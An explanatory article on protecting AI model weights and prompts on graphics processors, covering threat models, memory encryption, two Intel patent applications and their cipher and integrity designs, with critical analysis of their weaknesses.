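# Securing AI workloads on graphics processors with encryption, content-based protection and resource management

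## What needs protecting on a graphics processor, and from whom?

A graphics processor, or GPU, is a chip built for parallel arithmetic. Manufacturers first made GPUs to draw images, and AI companies now use them to train and run models. Many organisations rent their GPUs from a cloud company, so a model's weights (the learned numbers that make up the model) and its users' data often sit in a machine that somebody else owns and administers. Securing an AI workload on a GPU means keeping the weights and data secret and unaltered while the chip works on them.

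Engineers can encrypt data in hardware, restrict access according to what the data is or who owns it (content-based protection), and control how customers share the chip. Two Intel patent applications, both titled *Graphics Security With Synergistic Encryption, Content-based And Resource Management Technology*, propose combining these methods (Zage, Janus and colleagues, 2022; Smith, Kumar and colleagues, 2022). Both describe designs but give no evidence that Intel built the whole scheme. Nvidia already sells GPUs with a confidential computing mode.

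### The path of one request

Suppose a company runs a language model on a rented machine with no special protection. The computer that contains the GPU, called the host, has a main processor (the CPU), system memory, an operating system, and drivers, the programs that the operating system uses to control devices. A cloud host usually also has a hypervisor, software that divides it into several virtual machines.

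Before the first user arrives, the company's serving software reads the weights from disk into system memory, and the driver copies them to the GPU's own memory. A model with 70 billion weights, at two bytes each, takes up 140 gigabytes. The weights then stay in GPU memory for as long as the service runs. When a user sends a question, the following happens:

1. The question reaches the host's network adapter under TLS, the encryption that web browsers use. In the layout that Zage and colleagues describe, it passes through an input/output hub and a memory hub into system memory.
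2. The serving software decrypts the question and turns the text into tokens, numbers that stand for words or pieces of words. Tokens give no secrecy, since anyone with the model's vocabulary can turn them back into text.
3. The CPU prepares a sequence of commands for the GPU. Commands and tokens cross the connecting bus, typically PCI Express. (Some GPUs share a chip or package with the CPU, and then the bus is internal.)
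4. The GPU's engines read the tokens and weights, do the arithmetic, and write intermediate values back to GPU memory. These values include a working record of the conversation so far, from which an attacker may be able to recover parts of the prompt.
5. The tokens of the answer return over the bus. The CPU turns them into text, encrypts the text and sends it to the user.

| Place | Weights | Prompt | Result |
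|---|---|---|---|
| Network | absent | encrypted | encrypted |
| Disk | encrypted, if the operator encrypts disks | absent, unless the operator keeps logs | absent, unless the operator keeps logs |
| System memory | plaintext during loading | plaintext | plaintext |
| Connecting bus | plaintext during loading | plaintext | plaintext |
| GPU memory | plaintext while the service runs | plaintext | plaintext |

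Stealing a prompt and stealing the weights are difficult for different reasons. A prompt of 1,000 tokens, at four bytes each, is only about four kilobytes, but a thief has to capture it while the GPU is generating the response or soon after. The weights stay in GPU memory for days or weeks, but the thief has to move 140 gigabytes off-site.

*Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026), a survey that covers trusted hardware, lists the three classic aims of computer security: confidentiality, integrity (nobody has tampered with the data or the computation) and availability. Integrity matters on a GPU because attackers can target commands as well as data. Someone who changes a single copy command can send a result to the wrong place without breaking a cipher. The tools below largely can't protect availability, since whoever owns the machine can unplug it.

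### Who might attack

The attacker with the least initial access is another tenant, a customer who shares the hardware and has an ordinary user's rights. The driver and the GPU's address translation should keep tenants out of each other's memory, but when they fail, a tenant may read data left behind by another job. LinuxSecurity described one such failure, CVE-2022-4139, in Intel's graphics driver for Linux. The driver did not always clear the GPU's translation lookaside buffer, a small store of recent address translations, so a program could keep using an address after the memory behind it had passed to someone else. This could cause random corruption or data leaks, though nobody had yet determined whether an attacker could target particular memory.

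An attacker who takes over the hypervisor or the driver can reach nearly everything. On an unprotected machine, the hypervisor can read the memory of every virtual machine, including decrypted prompts. The driver controls which commands the GPU runs and which memory they touch, so one command can copy the model's weights back to the host. Flaws at this level do occur. Intel (2025) gave a high severity rating to an advisory on its graphics software that covered, among other issues, incorrect default permissions in some firmware for its Arc B-series GPUs, which might have let someone with a privileged account on the host gain further privileges.

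An administrator at a cloud provider can use valid credentials to copy a disk, take a snapshot of a virtual machine's memory or install a modified driver, without exploiting any flaw. The administrator has much the same technical access as someone who has hacked the hypervisor, but their actions may not look like a break-in.

Someone with physical access to the machine, perhaps a technician, a thief or someone in the supply chain, can pull out a disk or attach a probe to the bus and record what crosses it. Memory modules are exposed as well. Intel's security announcement *TEE.fail* (2025) describes researchers from Georgia Tech and Purdue University who used an interposer, a device that sits between a processor and its memory, on servers with encrypted memory. They could still match ciphertext to plaintext where the data had few possible values. On a machine without memory encryption, the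 same device would capture the plaintext directly.

The GPU's maker is a more unusual potential attacker, because it has no account on the customer's machine but designed the circuits and writes and signs the firmware. A maker that acted in bad faith, or under orders from a government, could build in a hidden way to read memory. Encryption inside the GPU does not prevent this, and arguably makes customers more dependent on the maker, because the maker's hardware now handles the keys. In one set of claims by Zage and colleagues, the GPU contains a root of trust, meaning hardware that everyone has to assume is correct and from which other checks start. This hardware generates the seeds from which another part of the GPU derives its keys, so customers have to trust the maker.

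### The basic tools

Encryption at rest protects stored files, so a stolen disk is useless without the key. Encryption in transit protects messages as they travel, as TLS does for a user's question. Both are routine, but neither protects data once the serving software decrypts it for processing. Encryption in use is meant to cover that gap. In the hardware designs discussed here, the chip still computes on plaintext but encrypts whatever it writes to memory or sends over the bus, so plaintext exists only inside the chip.

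Memory encryption usually relies on a block cipher, which uses a secret key to turn a fixed-size block of data into ciphertext of the same size. The standard cipher, AES, works on blocks of 16 bytes, enough for eight two-byte weights. If each block is encrypted on its own with the same key, equal blocks produce equal ciphertext. An observer of a model with long runs of zeros would then see the same 16 bytes repeated and learn where the runs are.

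A tweak is an extra input to the cipher, such as a memory address, that removes the pattern by making equal data encrypt differently in different places. Intel (2022), in a white paper on the memory encryption in its CPUs, describes a mode of AES called XTS that uses the data's physical address as the tweak. Eight zero weights at address 4096 and eight more at address 8192 then produce ciphertexts that look unrelated. If someone moves ciphertext from one address to the other, the processor decrypts it to garbage.

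Intel states in the same paper that the feature does not protect against a malicious operating system or hypervisor. This is because the memory controller decrypts data for any software that the CPU allows to read the address, and the system software manages the page tables that select the key for each page. Encryption alone defeats a probe on the memory module, but keeping out the hypervisor also requires the processor to deny it access.

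Encryption also does not guarantee integrity. If someone flips one bit in the 16 encrypted bytes, the whole block decrypts under XTS to random-looking numbers, and the GPU computes with eight wrong weights and reports no error. A message authentication code (MAC), a short value computed from the data with a secret key, exposes the change. The writer stores the MAC with the data, and the reader recomputes it and compares the two. An attacker without the key has a negligible chance of producing a matching value.

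Authenticated encryption both hides data and detects changes to it. If a prompt crosses the bus under AES-GCM, a common scheme, the GPU receives ciphertext with a message authentication code (MAC) and discards the message if the MAC is wrong.

A MAC does not prevent replay, in which an attacker puts back an old but genuine copy of the data. Suppose a company replaces a model at noon because the old version reveals customers' names. An attacker who saved the morning's ciphertext and MAC writes both back to the same addresses. The key is still right and the MAC matches, so the GPU runs the old model. Preventing this requires freshness, the guarantee that data read from memory is the latest version. To provide it, the hardware needs a value that changes with every write, such as a counter that the MAC also covers and that the attacker cannot turn back.

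A trusted execution environment (TEE) combines several of these tools with access control. It is a part of a processor whose code and data the rest of the machine cannot read or change. *Confidential Computing*, an Intel white paper on AI, describes a TEE as separating a customer's data and code from the underlying software, administrators and other tenants, while the workload's owner holds the decryption key. Before handing over that key, the owner can ask for attestation, which is signed evidence of the device's hardware and the software it is running. A confidential virtual machine runs as a TEE, so the hypervisor cannot read its memory.

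A TEE shrinks the trusted computing base, which is all the hardware and software that must work correctly for the protection to hold. On an unprotected machine, the protection of a user's prompt depends on the CPU, the GPU, their firmware, the hypervisor, the host's operating system and the driver. A confidential virtual machine removes the hypervisor and the host's operating system from that list, at least for secrecy. The CPU, its firmware and everything inside the virtual machine remain on it, including the serving software and any bugs in it.

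Much of this protection is lost when the workload uses an ordinary GPU, because it covers only the CPU. The virtual machine has to pass prompts and weights in plaintext to a device that the hypervisor can still control. The Intel filings are one attempt to extend the protection across the bus and into the GPU.

### The Intel filings

Both applications go back to provisional application 63/108,691, which Intel filed on 2 November 2020. A provisional application secures an early filing date and is never examined. Intel filed the two full applications on 23 December 2020, and the US Patent and Trademark Office published them on 5 May 2022. Zage and colleagues' application, US 2022/0138286, has eighteen inventors and 24 claims, the numbered sentences that define what a patent would cover. Smith and colleagues' application, US 2022/0141026, has eight inventors and 18 claims. Four inventors are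 named on both. The Zage application also has a European counterpart, from Cowperthwaite, Ruan and colleagues, with the same title and inventors.

The title names three branches:

- **Encryption.** Zage and colleagues claim a computer in which a cryptographic engine sits in the path to storage and encrypts data with different keys, depending on which group of components the data comes from. A further claim bars the host's CPU from the keys.
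- **Content-based protection.** In the claims that fit this branch best, the GPU picks out confidential data that belongs to a virtual machine and encrypts it under a key of its own. One version uses a digital rights management key, and GPU makers had indeed encrypted films before AI models, as Microsoft's *GPU-Based Content Protection with D3D11 Video* documents.
- **Resource management.** Smith and colleagues claim a way to cut a neural network into slices and assign each slice to different hardware, for reasons of speed or security. One slice might run on the GPU's engines and another on CPU cores.

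Sorting the claims this way takes some judgement, because neither "content-based" nor "synergistic" appears in them. Several claims also don't fit neatly into any branch, including those on checking GPU commands with MACs and on replacing keys around a firmware update.

The patent office granted the application by Smith and colleagues on 8 July 2025, as US patent 12,353,520. The grant appears in Patent Leaderboard's *Alex Nayshtut*, a list of his patents for 2025. Nayshtut is an inventor on both applications, and the list has no other patent with this title, so the office does not seem to have granted the application by Zage and colleagues that year. The office may have granted it in another year or refused it, or Intel may have abandoned it.

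Even a granted patent is weak evidence of how well a design works. A patent examiner checks whether the claimed invention is new, whether it would have been obvious to a skilled engineer, and whether the text explains it well enough for such an engineer to make it. The examiner does not normally ask for a prototype, and does not test the design's speed or security. A published application is even weaker evidence, because the US patent office publishes most applications automatically about eighteen months after the earliest filing date. Applicants also often narrow their claims during examination, so the claims published in 2022 may be broader than those in the 2025 patent.

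The filings are good evidence of what Intel's engineers had worked out by the end of 2020 and how they expected the parts to fit together. Their drawings show each design "according to an embodiment", patent language for one possible version. Finding out whether any version is fast enough to use, or withstands the attackers described above, would require measurements and attacks on real hardware.

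## Where does a graphics processor encrypt data, and with whose key?

Zage and colleagues describe two places for the encryption circuits. In one design, each GPU lane, the strip of hardware inside a core that does the arithmetic for one thread, has its own small encryption engine. In the other, a larger engine sits between several processors and the memory they share. The position matters because data on the processor's side of the engine is in plaintext. It also affects how finely the chip can separate customers and which ciphers are fast enough. The cipher is the weakest part of the per-lane design.

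In both designs, the key is the tenant's only in that the hardware reserves it for the tenant's data. The hardware can generate the key itself, and the tenant doesn't need a copy. Zage and colleagues also mention loading a tenant's own key into the chip, but the tenant must still trust the chip not to use it for anyone else.

### An engine in every lane

A GPU core applies one instruction to many numbers at once, an approach called SIMD (single instruction, multiple data). A core with 32 lanes can multiply 32 pairs of numbers in one step. If each core serves only one tenant at a time, a job that needs ten lanes leaves 22 idle. Zage and colleagues want to let a second tenant use those 22 lanes, with encryption keeping the two tenants' data separate.

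Suppose company A has lanes 1 to 10 of a core and company B has lanes 11 to 32. When one of company A's threads stores a result, the following happens:

1. Lane 3 produces a four-byte number and issues a write request.
2. The key manager, the component that holds the keys, identifies company A as the tenant behind the request. If company A has no key yet, the key manager generates one and stores it with the company's credentials.
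3. The engine in lane 3 encrypts the number under company A's key. In the same clock cycles, the engine in lane 20 can encrypt a number for company B under a different key.
4. The GPU joins the result to company A's other ciphertext, possibly from several cores, and writes it to the cache and then to memory.

To read the number back, a thread sends a read request. The key manager finds company A's key and passes it to the engine of whichever lane will use the number. The GPU fetches the ciphertext, the engine decrypts it, and the lane computes with the plaintext. The lane doesn't have to be lane 3 again, because each key is assigned to a tenant rather than a lane.

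Zage and colleagues list several ways for the key manager to find the right key. It can keep a table that links each tenant's key to an identifier, such as a tenant number, a public key or a PASID (a number attached to a memory request that identifies the program's address space). It can also read a label stored with the data, keep a record of which engine encrypted the data and when, or use the credentials of the thread that makes the request.

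Some of these options are safer than others. Suppose a fault lets company B's thread read company A's memory. If the key manager chooses a key by the thread's credentials, it supplies company B's key, and company A's data decrypts to noise. If it chooses by a label on the data, it supplies company A's key, and company B gets the plaintext unless the hardware separately checks the requester's identity. PASIDs have a different weakness, because the operating system or hypervisor normally assigns them, and a hostile hypervisor might give company B's job company A's number.

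Sharing a core also requires companies A and B to run the same code in step, because the lanes run the same instruction at the same moment. Zage and colleagues think machine learning may meet this requirement, because it consists largely of sequences of matrix multiplications, with few branches that depend on the data. That seems plausible for two customers who use the same model from the same provider, but much less so for customers who bring their own programs.

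Encryption also doesn't protect data while it is in a lane's registers, the small stores that hold the numbers in use. Many GPUs have instructions that let one lane read a value directly from another lane's registers, and that value would never pass through an encryption engine. The GPU would have to block these instructions between tenants, so separation inside a core would still depend on ordinary access control.

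### A cipher small enough for a lane

AES is awkward to use in a lane. Its blocks are 16 bytes long, while a lane typically produces four or eight bytes at a time, and Zage and colleagues put its delay at up to 12 clock cycles. They suggest lighter ciphers with blocks of 32 or 64 bits, including Simon, Speck and PRINCE, but give figures only for K-cipher, a design from Intel's own laboratories:

| Version (two rounds) | Area | Delay | Clock cycles | Clock speed |
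|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32-bit K-cipher | 614 square micrometres | 613 picoseconds | 3 | 4.9 GHz |
| 64-bit K-cipher | 1,875 square micrometres | 767 picoseconds | 3 | 3.9 GHz |

These are design figures. *K-Cipher* (Kounavis, Deutsch and colleagues, 2020), which introduced the cipher, reports the same maximum delay and area from synthesis for Intel's 10-nanometre manufacturing process. In synthesis, software turns a circuit description into logic gates and estimates their size and speed, without anyone making a chip. The figures cover only encryption, but a lane that reads its data back must also decrypt it.

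The clock speeds in the table seem to be the highest at which the circuit can finish in three cycles, since three cycles at 4.9 GHz take 612 picoseconds. GPUs generally run more slowly, and at 2 GHz either version would finish in two cycles.

K-cipher is fast because it needs little computation. In each round, it adds key bits to the data in a single integer addition, rearranges the bits of the sum, and splits them into small groups, usually of eight bits. It then replaces each group with its inverse in a finite field, a number system with a finite number of elements. After the last round, it combines the result with more key bits. The designers expect two rounds to be enough for every input bit to influence all 32 output bits. AES, by comparison, uses at least ten rounds.

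In 2020, Kounavis and colleagues wrote that their ongoing security analysis suggested two to four rounds would be enough. Zage and colleagues use two in their table.

Two years later, Mahzoun, Kraleva and colleagues (2022), who were partly funded by Intel, published an attack in *Differential Cryptanalysis of K-Cipher*. Differential cryptanalysis compares the encryptions of pairs of inputs that differ in a known way. If some output differences turn up more often than they should, an attacker can use them to learn about the key. The team attacked a version of K-cipher with 24-bit blocks and recovered 240 secret bits, consisting of the key and other secret values called randomizers, in about 30 minutes on a standard desktop computer. The attack took about 2^29.7 steps, or 870 million, whereas guessing all 240 bits could take up to 2^240.

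Mahzoun and colleagues also showed how to extend the attack to any choice of parameters, which would include the 32-bit and 64-bit versions in the Intel application. The 30-minute figure applies only to the 24-bit version, and larger blocks may take much longer. Kounavis returned to the subject a year later in *On the Efficacy of Differential Cryptanalysis Attacks on K-Cipher* (2023). Even so, a practical attack on a close relative is a bad sign for a cipher meant to isolate cloud customers from one another, and two rounds look like too few.

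A short key could also weaken the design. Zage and colleagues assume that the key can be much longer than the block, but a European patent on the cipher, *Bit-Length Parameterizable Cipher* (2024), describes a method that uses exactly as many key bits as plaintext bits. With 32-bit blocks, that allows only 4.3 billion keys, which a desktop computer can try quickly. Secret randomizers would make this search harder, so an engineer building the lane design would have to keep them secret or supply a longer key.

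Later work suggests that a more careful cipher can also run in three clock cycles. *BipBip* (Belkheyar, Daemen and colleagues, 2023) presents a cipher with 24-bit blocks for encrypting pointers, the memory addresses that programs store and pass around. Santosh Ghosh of Intel Labs worked on both BipBip and K-cipher. BipBip decrypts in three cycles at 4.5 GHz on a 10-nanometre process, even with 11 rounds, a 256-bit key and a 40-bit tweak. Its designers aim for 96 bits of security, meaning that an attack should take about 2^96 steps. They optimised it for decrypting pointers inside a CPU, so the result may not carry over to the much heavier traffic of a GPU lane.

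### The trouble with 32-bit blocks

Blocks this small are a problem even for a flawless cipher. For any one key, a 32-bit cipher is a fixed shuffle of the 2^32 (about 4.3 billion) possible blocks. Zage and colleagues argue that an attacker cannot tell which shuffle is in use because there are (2^32)! of them, which they estimate at about 2^(3.2 × 10^10).

That estimate is too low. Stirling's formula gives the base-2 logarithm of N! as roughly N × (log₂ N − 1.44). With N = 2^32, this is 4.29 billion × 30.56, or 1.3 × 10^11, so the exponent should be about four times as large. The mistake makes no practical difference, because a 128-bit key can select at most 2^128 of these shuffles. That is still far too many to search, but an attacker can learn a good deal without identifying the shuffle.

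The simplest leak comes from repeated data. Each 32-bit block holds two weights of two bytes each. Suppose a company has pruned its model, setting many unimportant weights to zero so that it runs faster. Part of a weight matrix might then look like this in memory (the ciphertexts are invented):

| Block | Weights | Encrypted with the key only | Encrypted with the key and an address tweak |
|---|---|---|---|
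| 1 | 0.031, −0.012 | 7C19E205 | 41B80D9A |
| 2 | 0, 0 | A35F08D1 | E627933C |
| 3 | 0, 0 | A35F08D1 | 18CA70F5 |
| 4 | 0.007, 0.022 | 924EB760 | 5D03AE88 |
| 5 | 0, 0 | A35F08D1 | C971164B |

Without the tweak, anyone who can read the ciphertext will notice that A35F08D1 is very common and guess that it means a pair of zeros. They can then map where the company removed connections from its network, but they can't read the values of the remaining weights. AES without a tweak has the same flaw, but eight weights in a row must be zero for one of its blocks to be all zeros. If half the weights were zero and scattered at random, one AES block in 256 would be all zeros, compared with one 32-bit block in four.

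Other values repeat as well. A model with 70 billion two-byte weights fills 35 billion 32-bit blocks, about eight times the number of possible values, so each value that occurs appears at least eight times on average. An observer could rank the ciphertexts by frequency and compare them with the ranked weight pairs of a similar public model, which might identify some of the most common pairs.

Prompts may be at greater risk than weights. If the software stores each token as a four-byte number, one token fills exactly one block. Under a single key with no tweak, the same token then always produces the same ciphertext. This amounts to a substitution cipher, so common words and punctuation would stand out by their frequency.

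An attacker who can also choose some of the input does not need to guess. Datta (2023), in *Cryptanalysis*, describes the general method, called a codebook or dictionary attack, in which the attacker has every possible block encrypted once and stores the results. For 32-bit blocks, the full codebook has 2^32 entries. If the attacker sorts them by ciphertext and stores only the four-byte plaintexts, the codebook takes up about 17 gigabytes, which fits on an ordinary laptop. A codebook for 64-bit blocks would need about 150 million terabytes.

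Token codebooks are far smaller. For a model with a vocabulary of 130,000 tokens, 130 prompts of 1,000 tokens each would be enough to encrypt every token once. The resulting table would be about half a megabyte, and it would decode the prompts of every user whose data shares that key. In the lane design, the key belongs to the tenant, which here is the company running the service, not the individual user.

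Zage and colleagues accept that a dictionary attack on a 32-bit cipher would take about 2^32 operations, but they dismiss the threat. They argue that an attacker inside the victim's domain can read or overwrite the data directly and so doesn't need a dictionary, while an attacker outside it has only ciphertext and so has no known plaintext from which to build one.

But an attacker who can read only ciphertext may still be able to choose some of the text being encrypted. A cloud administrator who can copy the GPU's memory could open an account with the victim's chatbot and send it chosen prompts, which the service would then encrypt under the victim's key. Someone with a probe on the memory could do the same. Either attacker could also use this method to obtain the known inputs that a differential attack needs, although with less control over them than in a laboratory.

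An address tweak would remove most of these patterns, because the attacker would need a separate codebook for every address. Zage and colleagues use tweaks elsewhere in the application, in a design that ties encryption to individual data objects. For the per-lane engines, they describe a key for each tenant but do not mention a tweak. They do not rule one out, so an engineer could add it, though it would take up some chip area and might add delay.

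Belkheyar and colleagues treat the tweak as essential to a small cipher's security. For BipBip, they formally claim a limit on an attacker's chance of guessing a plaintext they have not yet seen. For any single tweak, that limit guarantees nothing once the attacker has obtained about 12 million of the 16.8 million possible blocks. The rest of the memory stays protected only because other tweaks shuffle the blocks differently.

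In the lane design, the GPU can join pieces of one tenant's ciphertext before storing them, and the key manager can give several lanes the same key so that a workload can use wider numbers. Neither feature enlarges the blocks if each lane still encrypts its own four bytes separately. Four 32-bit ciphertexts stored side by side take up as much space as an AES block, but an attacker can still look up each one separately.

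### One engine on the memory path

Zage and colleagues describe a converged cryptographic engine for computers in which several accelerators, such as a GPU and a deep-learning processor, use the same memory. The accelerators send plaintext over a protected path to this shared engine, which sits in front of the memory controller. Separate encryption hardware in each accelerator would take more area and power, as would separate circuits for detecting tampering and replay. With a shared engine, the maker also has only one engine to update.

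Before any data moves, a TEE or the computer's startup firmware divides the keys into key domains. A key domain is a set of keys that only one group of trusted components may use. Each key has a number, its KeyID, so that components can refer to it without handling the key. Suppose the CPU gets KeyIDs 0 to 15, a group that includes the GPU gets 16 to 31, and a group of other accelerators gets 32 to 47. When the GPU stores something:

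1. The GPU sends the plaintext to the engine over the protected path.
2. The engine identifies the GPU as the sender and finds the group it belongs to.
3. The engine encrypts the data with one of the keys numbered 16 to 31 and records which one it used.
4. The memory controller stores the ciphertext.

To read data, the GPU sends a request to the engine, which fetches the ciphertext through the memory controller. The engine looks up the key it used to encrypt the data, decrypts the data and returns the plaintext over the protected path. If an accelerator in the other group reads the same address, the engine may use only keys 32 to 47, and decrypting with those produces noise.

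Several measures keep the CPU out of the accelerators' domains. It never receives their keys. PCONFIG, the CPU instruction that sets up memory-encryption keys, fails if software uses it on one of these domains. Hardware can also check the KeyID in every request from the CPU and block requests with KeyIDs from 16 to 47. The CPU can't use the protected path either, so a hypervisor that reads the GPU's part of memory gets only ciphertext. The memory encryption in Intel's CPUs, described earlier, doesn't provide this protection on its own.

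Blocking the CPU's access does not protect prompts and weights while they pass through system memory on their way to the GPU. The customer would need another way to deliver them securely, such as a confidential virtual machine with an encrypted connection to the GPU. The results also need protection on their way back.

A hostile driver might also avoid the key restrictions by having the GPU fetch the data. The engine would decrypt it because the request comes from the GPU. Zage and colleagues limit the damage with a rule that a group's data may be encrypted only with that group's keys, so a copy written back to memory would still be unreadable to the CPU. But the engine can enforce this rule only on data that passes through it. A GPU that could send plaintext out by another route, such as a network connection, would need a separate control there.

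If companies A and B share one GPU and the engine identifies senders only by device, both companies' data falls in the same key domain. To separate them, Zage and colleagues let one accelerator, or one part of it, belong to several groups. The engine then chooses the key based on either a tag that the accelerator attaches to the data or the address range. This works only if an attacker cannot forge the tag or change the range, so an untrusted driver must not control either.

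The application doesn't tie the engine to one cipher. Zage and colleagues give the example of Intel's existing memory encryption, which uses AES with an address tweak. A shared engine built that way would avoid the problems of 32-bit blocks.

### Comparing the two placements

| | Engine in every lane | Shared engine |
|---|---|---|
| Likely cipher | K-cipher or another with 32-bit or 64-bit blocks | AES, with 128-bit blocks |
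| Area grows with | number of lanes | memory bandwidth |
| Energy goes on | every transfer between a lane and the cache | transfers to and from memory |
| Finest separation | tenants within one core | devices, or parts of a device that have reliable tags |
| Where plaintext exists in the chip | registers and arithmetic units | registers, arithmetic units, caches and the path to the engine |

Going by the published figures, chip area is not a serious obstacle to the per-lane design. A GPU with 16,000 lanes would need about 10 square millimetres for 32-bit K-cipher engines, or perhaps 20 if decryption needs the same area again. The largest AI chips measure around 800 square millimetres, so the engines would take up one to three per cent of the chip. More cipher rounds, an address tweak, key storage and the wiring to deliver keys would each add to the total.

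A shared engine can also be large. An AES circuit that accepts one 16-byte block per cycle at 2 GHz handles 32 gigabytes per second. A PC with 100 gigabytes per second of memory bandwidth would need four such circuits, but a data-centre GPU with 3 terabytes per second would need nearly a hundred. Such a GPU also usually has its own memory, so the engine would have to sit inside the GPU and could no longer serve the other accelerators. The savings from sharing are therefore clearest in PCs and other devices with limited power, the examples Zage and colleagues give.

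A shared engine probably uses less power than engines in the lanes, although the K-cipher table has no power figures. During a matrix multiplication, a GPU reads the same numbers from its cache many times. Engines in the lanes have to decrypt them on every read, while a shared engine decrypts them once, when they arrive from memory. The 12-cycle delay of AES would also be much easier to hide in a shared engine, because it would add little to a GPU memory access, which typically takes hundreds of cycles. Engines in the lanes would add that delay to every cache access.

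The per-lane design protects data better when the GPU's own access controls fail. For example, the flaw in Intel's Linux driver described earlier let a program keep using an out-of-date address. If the lanes used a separate key for each tenant, and the key manager chose keys by the requester's credentials, such a program would read noise, even if the data was still in the cache. A shared engine leaves plaintext in the cache, so the program could read it without the request reaching the engine.

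Both placements leave data in the registers as plaintext, because the arithmetic units need it in that form. When the GPU reassigns a lane from company A to company B, it must clear the registers first, or company B may be able to read the data company A left there.

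## How does it detect altered, reordered or outdated data?

Encryption alone does not reveal that someone has replaced the GPU's data. Under AES-XTS, an altered block decrypts to noise without raising an error, and an old block put back at its original address decrypts correctly because the key and address are the same.

The US standards agency NIST states in its approval of AES-XTS that the mode does not authenticate the data or its source. Processor makers use it for memory largely because it adds little overhead. According to *SecDDR* (2022), a paper on memory protection, Intel and AMD extended encryption to all of memory by leaving out the counters that earlier designs stored for each block. The Hacker News (2025) reported that researchers have since replayed encrypted memory on real servers in an attack called Battering RAM.

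In the Intel filings, Zage and colleagues add checks on data that leaves the GPU's memory and later returns, and Smith and colleagues add checks on the commands and data the host sends.

### Moving encrypted pages

When memory runs short, an operating system moves pages, usually blocks of 4,096 bytes, to slower storage and brings them back when a program needs them. A page often returns to a different physical address, where AES-XTS would decrypt it to meaningless data. The operating system could pin such pages so that they never move, but they would then take up memory even when no program is using them.

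Zage and colleagues instead have the GPU change the encryption before a page leaves:

1. The GPU's direct memory access (DMA) engine, a circuit that copies data between memories, converts the page from AES-XTS to an authenticated mode such as AES-GCM, under a separate paging key. The new encryption does not depend on the address.
2. The GPU increments a global counter and writes the MAC of the converted data into a "MAC page", in a region of memory that the CPU can't read.
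3. The ciphertext moves to system memory or to a disk.
4. When the ciphertext returns, the GPU recomputes the MAC and compares it with the stored one. If they match, the GPU converts the page back to AES-XTS, using the new address. If they differ, it does not use the page.

The counter also helps keep the encryption secure, because AES-GCM needs a starting value, called an initialization vector (IV), that never repeats under the same key. If two pages share an IV and a key, anyone can combine their ciphertexts to cancel out the encryption and learn where the plaintexts differ. A 64-bit counter would take more than 500,000 years to repeat at a million page-outs a second. But Zage and colleagues let it restart when the whole GPU resets, so the GPU would then need a new paging key.

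Each MAC page has this layout:

| Contents | Size in bytes |
|---|---|
| 254 MACs of 16 bytes each | 4,064 |
| MAC of the previous MAC page | 16 |
| Counter value for this MAC page | 8 |
| Counter value for the previous MAC page | 8 |
| Total | 4,096 |

The total is exactly one ordinary page. (Another passage in the application mentions 256 MACs, but that many would leave no room for the other fields.)

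Each MAC page contains the MAC of the previous page, so the pages form a chain. Suppose there are three pages, with counter values 41, 42 and 43. The protected region may hold only one MAC page, so the GPU keeps page 43 there and stores the older two where an attacker can change them. To check data whose MAC is in page 41, the GPU first checks page 42 against the MAC recorded in page 43. It then checks page 41 against the MAC recorded in page 42, and uses page 41 to check the data.

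Suppose the GPU moves out some customer data at count 41, brings it back, changes it, and moves it out again at count 42. An attacker who restores the earlier ciphertext fails, because its MAC does not match the entry in MAC page 42. Replacing MAC page 42 with an older one also fails, because page 43 contains the MAC of the real page 42, and the attacker cannot change page 43.

However, page 41 still contains a valid MAC for the earlier version. If a hostile driver could direct the GPU to that entry, the old ciphertext would pass the check. The GPU therefore needs its own record that the latest version has count 42. Zage and colleagues store a counter value in an internal register with an identifier for the data, but they do not explain how the GPU would do this for thousands of pages. Without such a record, the GPU can use the chain to verify that it once wrote the data, but not that the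 data is current.

Checking old data could also be slow. The application does not say how much data each MAC covers. If it is 4,096 bytes, one MAC page covers about a megabyte, and moving 10 gigabytes out of GPU memory creates about 9,600 MAC pages, which take up 39 megabytes, only 0.4 per cent extra. But to check the oldest four kilobytes, the GPU would have to read almost all 39 megabytes. In a tree, where each page holds the MACs of up to 254 others, it would need to read only two or three pages. The chain takes less work when data leaves, because the GPU adds to the end instead of updating several levels of a tree. It therefore suits data that comes back soon. Zage and colleagues give no measurements for checking old data or for adding to the chain.

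Nvidia's GPUs use a simpler method to protect pages during transfer. Yang and Jog (2026), in *LÆGIS*, examined how Nvidia's driver moves pages between a confidential virtual machine and an H100 GPU. The driver encrypts each 4-kilobyte page with AES-GCM, and both ends increase the IV with every transfer, so an old ciphertext no longer matches. This method needs no chain or tree because the design treats the memory at both ends as protected, which leaves the page exposed only during the transfer. In the Intel design, a page may spend hours in memory that an attacker controls.

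Counting transfers in order makes paging slow, because the driver cannot encrypt a page until its turn comes. Yang and Jog measured the driver's encryption software at about 1.3 gigabytes per second, or three microseconds per page. They propose storing an IV for each two-megabyte block in the GPU's memory, so the CPU can encrypt pages early and in any order. In their simulations, programs ran 2.2 times as fast on average. The measured speed does not apply to the Intel design, where the GPU's own hardware does the encryption.

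### Checking commands from the host

A command buffer is a list of commands that the host prepares for the GPU. An ordinary MAC over the list would not be enough, because the commands point to data elsewhere in memory, one buffer can call another, and the driver may have to change addresses after the application has written the commands.

Smith and colleagues assume that the application runs in a TEE and shares a secret session key with the GPU. They add two commands. VERIFY MAC makes the GPU check a MAC that the application computed, and GEN MAC makes the GPU compute one for a result. A buffer that runs a model on one prompt might look like this:

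1. Copy the weights from the host into the GPU's protected memory.
2. VERIFY MAC for the weights.
3. Copy the prompt into protected memory.
4. VERIFY MAC for the prompt.
5. Run the model.
6. GEN MAC for the answer.
7. VERIFY MAC for the command buffer itself.

The GPU copies the weights into protected memory before checking them, because the host can't alter them there. If it checked them while they were still in the host's memory, an attacker could change them between the check and the copy.

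For the last check, the GPU keeps a digest, a short value that it updates with every command it executes. At the end of the buffer, it uses the digest to check the MAC for the whole command list. If someone has added, removed or changed a command, the check fails. The application's TEE then checks the MAC on the answer in the same way.

### Swapping two buffers

MACs alone do not guarantee the order of events. If buffer 1 calls buffer 2 and then buffer 3, an attacker could swap the contents of buffers 2 and 3 in memory. Each set of contents would still match its own MAC, and buffer 1 would be unchanged because it contains only the addresses of the other two.

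Smith and colleagues therefore include a sequence number in every MAC. The GPU keeps its own count and uses the next number each time it performs a check. In their example, buffer 2 copies two regions of data and buffer 3 copies three. The regions here have the letters P to T:

| Sequence number | What the GPU checks |
|---|---|
| 1 | region P, copied by buffer 2 |
| 2 | region Q, copied by buffer 2 |
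| 3 | buffer 2 |
| 4 | region R, copied by buffer 3 |
| 5 | region S, copied by buffer 3 |
| 6 | region T, copied by buffer 3 |
| 7 | buffer 3 |
| 8 | buffer 1 |

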